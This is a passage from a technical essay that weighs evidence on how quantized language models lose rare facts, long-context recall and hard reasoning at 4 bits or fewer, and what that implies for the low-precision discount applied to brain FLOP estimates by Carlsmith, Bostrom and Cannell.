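| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

These figures probably overstate the repair. They cover only questions that the 4-bit model got wrong, so the score could only rise from zero, and they don't count any correct answers that the repair broke. Almost any change to the model would correct some of the answers it had narrowly got wrong. The amplification factor also varied from 2 to 9 between models, so each model needed its own tuning. Still, the gain from protecting two layers is too large to be only luck, and it suggests that much of the 4-bit loss in Llama came from giving every layer the same precision when some need more than others.

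The same repairs failed at 2 bits, and so did EoRA, which adds a small correction to each matrix. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model needs retraining, though they tested only a few repairs and mostly one rounding method. They also note that the two kinds of failure aren't tied to particular bit widths. This is consistent with the results for 4-bit activations, where perplexity rose sharply in unrotated models but rotated versions worked well.

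### Training a network to tolerate rounding

Quantization-aware training can provide the strongest evidence against the claim that a loss is due to too few bits. During training, the software computes each output with rounded weights, but it calculates the updates as if there were no rounding and applies them to a 16-bit copy of the weights. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so without this method the training procedure would usually have no information about how to adjust the weight. Some developers instead train networks from scratch with weights that can take only three values, but starting from a finished model takes less computation.

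Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, tested the approach on three reasoning models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At 3 bits, they compared training a model to reproduce written solutions to mathematics problems with training it to match the full-precision model's next-token probabilities, which is called distillation. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved.

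| Version of Qwen3-4B | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 82.9 |
| 3-bit, plain rounding | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-bit, trained on written solutions | 14.4 | 81.8 | 88.3 | 61.5 |
| 3-bit, trained by distillation | 37.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 73.6 |

Training brought a model that could solve almost nothing to within 9.3 points of the original at the same bit width. Most of the remaining loss was on AIME, the hardest test, where the trained model still solved about a third fewer problems than the original, compared with 3 percent fewer on the other two tests.

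Plain rounding is a weak baseline, though, because GPTQ calibrated on reasoning text kept most of the same model's ability in tests by Lian and colleagues. Lv and colleagues' results for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model allow a fairer comparison. With 3-bit GPTQ, the model lost 11.7 points on AIME and 12.8 on MATH-500. After distillation, it lost 7.2 and 8.2 points, so distillation removed a little over a third of the loss under GPTQ.

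Reinforcement learning after distillation added another 1.3 points on average. Without distillation, it raised the plainly rounded model's average only from 10.4 to 10.8 percent, because a model that never produces a correct answer receives no reward. Lv and colleagues also found that starting from weights already rounded with GPTQ made training faster and the resulting model more accurate. They report that their full procedure also recovers performance at 2 bits, which fits Zhou and colleagues' view that only retraining can repair collapse.

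The training text also affects how much ability a model recovers. Models trained on mathematical reasoning recovered their mathematics best, and one that switched from a mathematical calibration set to Wikipedia articles got worse before it slowly improved. It is therefore risky to infer from the scores that training restores every lost ability, especially since Lv and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and science questions, but not rare facts, other languages or long documents. A fact that appears in only a few web pages is unlikely to come up in 94,000 mathematics problems, so training on them would do little to preserve it.

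### Which losses look removable

The losses in using information from the prompt look the easiest to remove with better rounding, at least at 4 bits. Rotation restored nearly all of Qwen3-4B's recall from documents, and the large differences between 4-bit methods at 128,000 tokens suggest that much of the damage in long texts also comes from the method. The exception is questions about longer documents, where the full-width rotation hardly improved the LongBench score.

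Much of the reasoning loss at 3 bits also depends on the method, because better calibration or further training recovered most of it. No method in these tests fully recovered performance on hard competition problems. Rounding a finished modern model to 2 bits almost always breaks it, and the evidence that training can prevent this covers only a few abilities.

Recall of stored facts is the most persistent loss. Better rotation removed only about half of the TriviaQA loss in the most favourable case, and protecting important attention heads removed none of it. But this doesn't prove that the facts need more bits. In the activation tests the weights stayed at 16 bits, so the model still held every fact but computed too coarsely to retrieve some of them. Rounding the weights does impose a hard limit, because a network can't store more information than its weights have bits. If the estimate of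 about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter is right, this limit forces a network filled to capacity to forget facts only below about 2 bits per weight. The losses at 3 and 4 bits would then come from storing the facts inefficiently, which better rounding or training could in principle improve.

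## What the losses do to the low-precision discount on brain FLOP estimates

The precision discount turns a count of the brain's operations into a smaller number of 16-bit FLOPs. Suppose that synapses handle N spikes a second, that each spike takes one operation to model, and that trained networks keep their abilities with b-bit numbers. Then each operation should count as only a fraction of a 16-bit FLOP. There are two common ways to choose the fraction:

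linear rule: discounted estimate = N × (b/16)

squared rule: discounted estimate = N × (b/16)²

The linear rule counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. The squared rule counts it as a sixteenth, because the circuitry in a multiplier grows with the square of the bit width. The table applies both rules to N = 10¹⁵, the logarithmic midpoint of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

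| Rule | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Squared | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10¹³ |

A network that loses abilities at 4 bits is poor evidence that 4 bits are enough, so the losses in quantized models affect the choice of bit width b. The choice of discount rule matters about as much, because it changes the 4-bit estimate by a factor of four.

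### What a chip saves with fewer bits

*Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (Abdolrashidi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used both rules to compare image-recognition networks. The linear rule describes hardware that people can buy, such as NVIDIA's A100 processor, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. At those peak speeds, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 3.2 processors at 16 bits, 1.6 at 8 bits and 0.8 at 4 bits.

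The squared rule comes from the way a circuit multiplies two n-bit numbers. It pairs every bit of one with every bit of the other and adds up the results, which takes n² pairs, or 256 at 16 bits, 64 at 8 and 16 at 4. In 2021, Abdolrashidi and colleagues knew of no hardware whose total resource use fell this fast, but gate counts support the rule for the multiplier itself. In one standard design, according to *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), a 16-bit multiplier has 1,456 logic gates and an 8-bit one has 344.

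Energy measurements agree with the squared rule for multiplication but not for addition. The usual reference is Horowitz (2014), *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, whose figures V0XNIHILI transcribed into a short program, *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip*. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 picojoules and multiplying two 32-bit ones takes 3.1, 15.5 times as much for four times the bits. Adding takes 0.03 picojoules at 8 bits and 0.1 at 32, only 3.3 times as much.

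The simplest model of a synapse involves no multiplication. A spike either arrives or doesn't, and when it does, the synapse raises or lowers the neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can model that with one addition. The squared rule therefore doesn't apply, and the discount at 4 bits is at most a factor of four, not sixteen. The rule would apply to a model based on firing rates, in which the computer multiplies each rate by a synaptic strength, as an artificial network does.

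Neither rule is accurate when the baseline is a 16-bit floating-point format. BF16 uses 9 of its 16 bits for the sign and exponent, and its multiplier combines two 8-bit significands. That requires multiplying 64 pairs of bits, the same as in an 8-bit integer multiplier, although BF16 also needs circuitry to handle the exponents. So replacing BF16 with 8-bit integers should save less on multiplication than the squared rule implies.

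For additions, the error goes the other way. *PokeBNN* (2022), a study of networks with one-bit weights and activations, reports that adding 16-bit floating-point numbers uses 13 to 23 times as much energy as adding 8-bit integers, while the linear rule predicts a factor of two. Most of that saving must come from switching to integers, since the 16-bit floating-point additions also used four to five times as much energy as 32-bit integer ones. The two rules can therefore be wrong by several times in either direction. Comparing 8-bit integers with 4-bit ones is safer, because only the width changes.

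### Early estimates that counted bits

People described the brain's computation in bits long before language models were quantized. Robert Freitas (1996) reportedly started from 10¹⁴ bits a second and divided them into 64-bit words, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second. This conversion follows the linear rule, with 64 bits as the baseline.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts every bit as an operation, which raises its estimate. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which he rounded to about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Freitas instead counted 64 bits as one operation. Dividing Bostrom's unrounded figure by 64 would give about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

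Bostrom uses a firing rate of 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.1 to 1, partly because of a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would need more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Replacing 100 with 1 lowers Bostrom's total a hundredfold, more than any plausible choice of bit width could.

### Carlsmith's 8 bits

In his full report, Carlsmith writes that the precision needed depends on how many synaptic strengths and voltages a neuron can tell apart, and he collects several estimates from neuroscience.

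- Koch (1999) doubted that a neuron's voltage can vary by more than about 100 distinguishable steps, given the noise, which makes 6 to 7 bits.
- Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths.
- Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) cited evidence for 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits per synapse.
- Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) wrote that some synapses may have as few as two strengths, which is a single bit.

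Carlsmith writes, "I'd guess that 8 bits would be adequate." Assuming one operation per spike, he estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ "(8-bit) FLOP/s" for the signals that pass through synapses, and then says that he won't keep specifying the precision. He counts each 8-bit operation as one FLOP, so his range includes no discount for low precision.

It is therefore easy to discount his range too much. Counting his operations as 16-bit and cutting them to 4 bits divides the estimate by 4 or 16, depending on the rule. But if the operations were 8-bit to begin with, going to 4 bits divides it by only 2 or 4.

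Carlsmith's estimates also cover both synaptic strengths, which correspond to weights, and the voltage, which is a running total of contributions from thousands of synapses. Running totals usually need more bits than the numbers added to them. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) calculates that the largest layer of a common image-recognition network, which adds up 4,608 products at a time, needs a 17-bit running total to be exact with 2-bit inputs and a 25-bit one with 6-bit inputs. IBM Research also describes multiplying in low precision and adding in higher precision as a standard technique. A network called 4-bit may therefore do its additions in 16 or 32 bits.

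A neuron doesn't seem to keep an exact total. If Koch is right, noise hides everything beyond the first 6 or 7 bits of the voltage, so an 8-bit total would be enough, though exact arithmetic would need more, and a 4-bit total would be too coarse. Evidence that synapses store only a bit or a few bits therefore doesn't show that the additions can be equally coarse.

These biological estimates support the discount independently of how well language models survive quantization. If someone showed that each synaptic operation carries 5 bits of useful precision, a simulation with 5 or 6 bits would presumably do whatever the brain does, and the trivia that language models lose at low precision would be irrelevant. But the estimates range from a quarter of a bit to 7 bits, so people turn to artificial networks for support.

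### Cannell's argument about the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell, who founded a marketplace for computing power, uses both kinds of evidence in his online essay *Brain Efficiency*, where he argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a computer that uses as much power. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second at low to medium precision, and he assumes 8 bits for the more precise synapses.

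He gives three reasons for 8 bits. Research suggests that artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, measurements in the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) suggest an average of about 5 bits per synapse, and 8 bits is roughly the point at which digital multipliers start to outperform analog ones. He adds that most synapses are probably much less precise, some having only one bit, and that a network that runs without learning can use far fewer bits.

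Precision has a much larger effect in Cannell's calculation than in the discount. An analog device represents a number as a physical quantity, such as the charge that crosses a membrane. Random variation makes that quantity less precise, and each additional bit takes about four times as many charge carriers. Cannell puts an 8-bit analog multiplication at about 100,000 carriers, and by the same scaling a 4-bit one would need a few hundred. Halving the bits would cut the minimum energy of a synapse by a factor of about 256, but it cuts the resources a digital operation needs by a factor of only 2 to 4. A mistake about b would therefore distort an argument about the brain's energy far more than an estimate of its FLOP/s.

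The essay led to a public contest, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. In the discussion, Cannell said he thought artificial networks need about 8 bits to store a weight long term, because learning has to add up many small, noisy changes, but could use 4 bits or slightly fewer to run or to calculate those changes. Another reply there, evidently also his, predicts that the industry "will probably end up at 4b or so, similar to the brain".

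Averaging over many 4-bit synapses could let people weigh considerations that differ by less than a sixteenth, though one commenter argued that such synapses would make this impossible. If 10,000 synapses each have an independent error of about a sixteenth, the average of their signals has an error about 100 times smaller, because the errors partly cancel. But this takes many imprecise operations to produce one fairly precise result, and larger quantized networks seem to keep their abilities in the same way.

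Another commenter in the same contest argued that Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation that a synapse performs. Describing what happens at a synapse may take a multiply-add, just as describing a falling leaf takes many calculations, but the synapse may not contribute that much to thought. A later comment on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* notes that a chip rated at a million FLOP/s can add or multiply any million pairs of numbers each second. Nobody can give a brain such a list of pairs, so a rate of synaptic operations measures something else. If these critics are right, N may be much too large, and the number of bits per operation is a minor issue.

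The contest didn't settle the question of precision. Its organiser awarded four prizes, mostly for arguments about the minimum energy needed to erase a bit or send one along a wire. One winner calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable would use far less energy per bit than Cannell's supposed minimum. The organiser, who had been very sympathetic to the essay, became "much more skeptical" and thought its physical model was probably invalid. Cannell's figures for bits per synapse don't depend on that model, and his critics paid them little attention.

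### Average scores are the wrong test

Carlsmith asks how much computation a model would need to replicate the brain's task performance. Task performance includes everything people can do with their brains, such as recognising a face from childhood, following a long conversation, and speaking a second language. So the bit width has to be high enough to preserve the abilities that rounding damages most, and a score averaged over a few benchmarks can't show whether it is high enough.

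The hidden losses in language models occur where the any-task criterion is most demanding. Models with 4-bit activations were much more likely to lose rare facts than common ones, and a person's memory is full of rare facts, such as events that happened once and that nobody else knows about. The comparison shows that general-knowledge quizzes don't test what the criterion requires. It doesn't show that a low-precision brain would forget single events, because human memory may store them quite differently from language models.

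No network could pass a literal any-task test, since even two 16-bit formats give different answers to some questions. People are also inconsistent, and can fail at a task they managed the day before. A reasonable version of the test would require a low-bit network to do every kind of task about as well as it would at full precision, with no net loss beyond ordinary variation between runs. This would allow some answers to change from right to wrong if as many changed from wrong to right, but it would not allow recall to drop from 56 to 50 percent.

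By that standard, the evidence supports about 8 bits. Reasoning models with 8-bit weights, activations and KV cache stayed close to their originals, and FP8 models lost little in most tests, except perhaps on retrieval from very long inputs. When all three were cut to 4 bits, the smaller reasoning models lost much more.

Better methods might lower the figure to 6 or 4, but no 4-bit model in these tests both did its arithmetic at 4 bits and kept all of its abilities. Advocates of the discount have to show that such a model exists, because their argument depends on the claim that networks work at b bits.

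### Coarse weights and precise multiplication

Most of the well-known 4-bit results come from W4A16 models, which store their weights in 4 bits but still multiply in 16 bits, so they are little evidence that a network can compute at low precision.

The reason for building such models is the energy and time that go into moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from a computer's main memory at about 5. Loading a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as using it once. Loading a 4-bit weight takes 20. A W4A16 model saves 60 picojoules each time it loads a weight and nothing on the multiplication. (Processors reduce the difference by loading a weight once and using it for many inputs.)

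Engineers could build a circuit that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations directly. It would combine 64 pairs of bits, compared with 256 for two 16-bit numbers, so a discount of up to a factor of four would be fair for multiplication. On a standard multiplier the saving is much smaller. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* found that when two signed numbers of different widths enter a multiplier, the wider one mostly determines the power it uses. According to IBM Research, low-precision arithmetic on hardware built for higher precision still uses the full area and power.

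W4A16 results do support a discount on memory bandwidth, which may matter more than arithmetic for a simulated brain. Commenting on someone else's estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Cannell agreed that 10¹⁴ synaptic spikes a second was a good median. But he argued that a graphics processor would need to load about one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is a hundred times what an NVIDIA RTX 4090 can load. With 4-bit weights, the requirement would fall to about 50 cards. The bandwidth needed for weights is proportional to the number of bits in each one, so tests of models with low-bit stored weights are the right evidence for this discount.

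Taking N from the brain and b from artificial networks can also mix two ways of counting operations. An activation in an artificial network roughly corresponds to a neuron's firing rate, and a neuron needs several spikes to signal a rate. If a neuron signalled a 4-bit value by firing 0 to 15 times, it would send 7.5 spikes on average, and each spike would add one operation per synapse to N. A network with 4-bit activations would do the same work with one multiply-add per synapse. Multiplying the spike count by 4/16 would therefore give too high an estimate, because the spikes should first be grouped into fewer operations. But neurons may also carry information in the exact timing of spikes, as Cannell believes, and grouping the spikes would then lose some of it.

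### Networks that learn with low precision

Nearly all the losses come from networks trained at 16 bits or more and rounded afterwards. A brain develops with imprecise synapses, so it is more like a network trained with rounding than one rounded after training. Training with simulated rounding recovered much of the mathematical ability that 3-bit models had lost. On this view, the losses result from rounding after training, and 4 bits might well be enough for a network that had adapted to that precision from the start.

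This is a good reply, but it also weakens the original argument. The discount is based on language models that work at 4 bits, and nearly all of those were also rounded after training. Anyone who dismisses the failures because such networks are unlike a brain would have to dismiss the successes for the same reason. The evidence would then have to come from networks trained at low precision, which researchers have tested mainly on mathematics, programming and science, not on rare facts or long documents.

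Abdolrashidi and colleagues provide some of the better evidence of this kind. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25.5 million parameters, with both weights and activations rounded, so its multiplications were low-precision. The 4-bit version, which kept 8 bits in its first and last layers, classified 77.09 percent of test images correctly, slightly better than their 16-bit version. They think rounding stopped the network from fitting its training images too closely.

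The result shows that 4-bit arithmetic can support a substantial ability, but not that nothing is lost. The test is to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the network saw about 1,300 training examples of most of them, so the test requires hardly any rare knowledge. Image classification also takes a single pass through the network, with no long chain of steps in which errors could build up.

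Low precision makes learning itself difficult, because rounding erases small changes to a weight. If the values a weight can take are 0.129 apart, it could receive thousands of changes of 0.001 and stay the same. Quantization-aware training avoids this by keeping a 16-bit copy of the weights.

As far as anyone knows, a brain has no separate 16-bit copy to use, and it keeps learning for life. Cannell's 8 bits for storage reflect the need to keep learning. Carlsmith also budgets for learning separately from synaptic signaling. We can't determine from tests of frozen language models how many bits learning needs.

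Synapses with few levels could still learn if they changed at random. In the example, the weight could jump to the next level with a probability of 1 in 129 each time the rule required a change of 0.001, and the average change would be correct. The errors would partly cancel across a neuron's many synapses. Real synapses also behave randomly when a spike arrives, sometimes releasing a chemical signal and sometimes not. So the need to learn doesn't prove that each synapse stores 8 bits, although a computer that did the same would also need to generate random numbers.

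### Buying back lost bits with more parameters

Extra parameters can make up for lost precision, as Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found when they compared models of the same size in memory. Larger models also tended to lose less when researchers reduced their precision. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, about a thousand times the number of parameters in the largest models tested. If the trend continued that far, the brain could presumably work with very coarse operations.

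But extra parameters need extra operations. If a low-bit network needs k times as many operations to match a full-precision one, the linear rule becomes

discounted estimate = N × k × (b/16)

where N is now the number of operations that the full-precision network would need. With b = 4 and k = 2, the saving is a factor of two, and with k = 4 it disappears. Under the squared rule there would still be a saving of four with k = 4.

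Abdolrashidi and colleagues tested this trade by varying the width of ResNet-50 from half to twice the usual number of filters per layer. The widest version had 97.8 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the standard one, and did about four times as many multiplications. By the linear rule, running the widest network at 4 bits took about the same computing resources as running the standard one at 16 bits. For every 16-bit network they tried, they found a quantized network that was more accurate and used fewer resources. The mostly 4-bit networks offered the best trade overall.

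How the trade applies to the brain depends on what N measures. If N counts real synaptic operations, it already includes any extra synapses the brain needs because of its imprecision, so k is 1 and the full discount applies. This version of the argument is fairly robust, provided that the real operations are as coarse as people say. If the goal is to estimate what a well-designed computer would need, N is only an upper limit, because a machine with more precise numbers might do the same work with fewer operations. The estimate could then be lower for reasons unrelated to the discount.

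Abdolrashidi and colleagues measured average accuracy on photographs, so their results don't show whether extra parameters restore every ability. Larger language models kept their accuracy on definitions and trivia quite well, but some still lost accuracy on hard competition problems at 3 bits and on retrieval from very long texts with 4-bit weights. Nobody has tested whether a trillion parameters would remove those losses, let alone 10¹⁴.

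### How much the estimate changes

If meeting the any-task criterion takes 8 bits instead of the 4 assumed in the discount, the estimate doubles under the linear rule and quadruples under the squared rule. With N = 10¹⁵, the linear estimate rises from 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the squared estimate from 6.3 × 10¹³ to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dropping the discount would multiply the 4-bit estimate by 4 under the linear rule and by 16 under the squared rule.

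Other uncertainties in brain FLOP estimates are much larger than the one from choosing between 4 and 8 bits. Carlsmith's range, which does not include that choice, spans a factor of 10,000 because of uncertainty about the number of synapses, how often each one receives a spike, and how many operations each spike needs. The table compares these uncertainties with the choice of precision.

| Uncertain quantity | Range | Effect on the estimate |
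|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10 times |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 10 times |
| Operations per spike | 1 to 100 | 100 times |
| Bits per operation | 4 or 8 | 2 to 4 times |

The discount also depends on which operations are counted per spike. The low estimate of 1 counts a single addition. Higher estimates come from models that also track how a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, for which alone Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 operations. The evidence from quantized networks concerns large matrix multiplications, which IBM Research says make up over 90 percent of the operations in running or training a model. Software often keeps the remaining steps in higher precision. Extending the discount to a simulation of chemical signals that fade over 20 milliseconds would need separate evidence.

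The assumed hardware can change the estimate more than any factor in the table. Cannell argues that 10¹⁴ spikes a second would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on a graphics processor. Such a chip multiplies whole grids of numbers, so it would also process the roughly nine in ten possible connections that don't exist, and it would update everything 100 times a second whether or not a neuron had fired. Together these raise the estimate a thousandfold, while a 4-bit discount under the linear rule lowers it only fourfold.

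Published estimates differ even more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸, and the highest generally come from attempts to simulate the brain's chemistry in detail. That range spans 16 orders of magnitude, while a correction of 2 to 4 times is 0.3 to 0.6 of one order.

The correction can still matter when a conclusion is close to a threshold. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a single A100 could keep up at 4 bits, at least at its peak speed, but not at 8, so whether one A100 can match a brain would depend on the precision chosen. Precision would not change the answer if the estimate were 10¹³, which an A100 could reach at either width, or 10¹⁷, which is beyond it at both.
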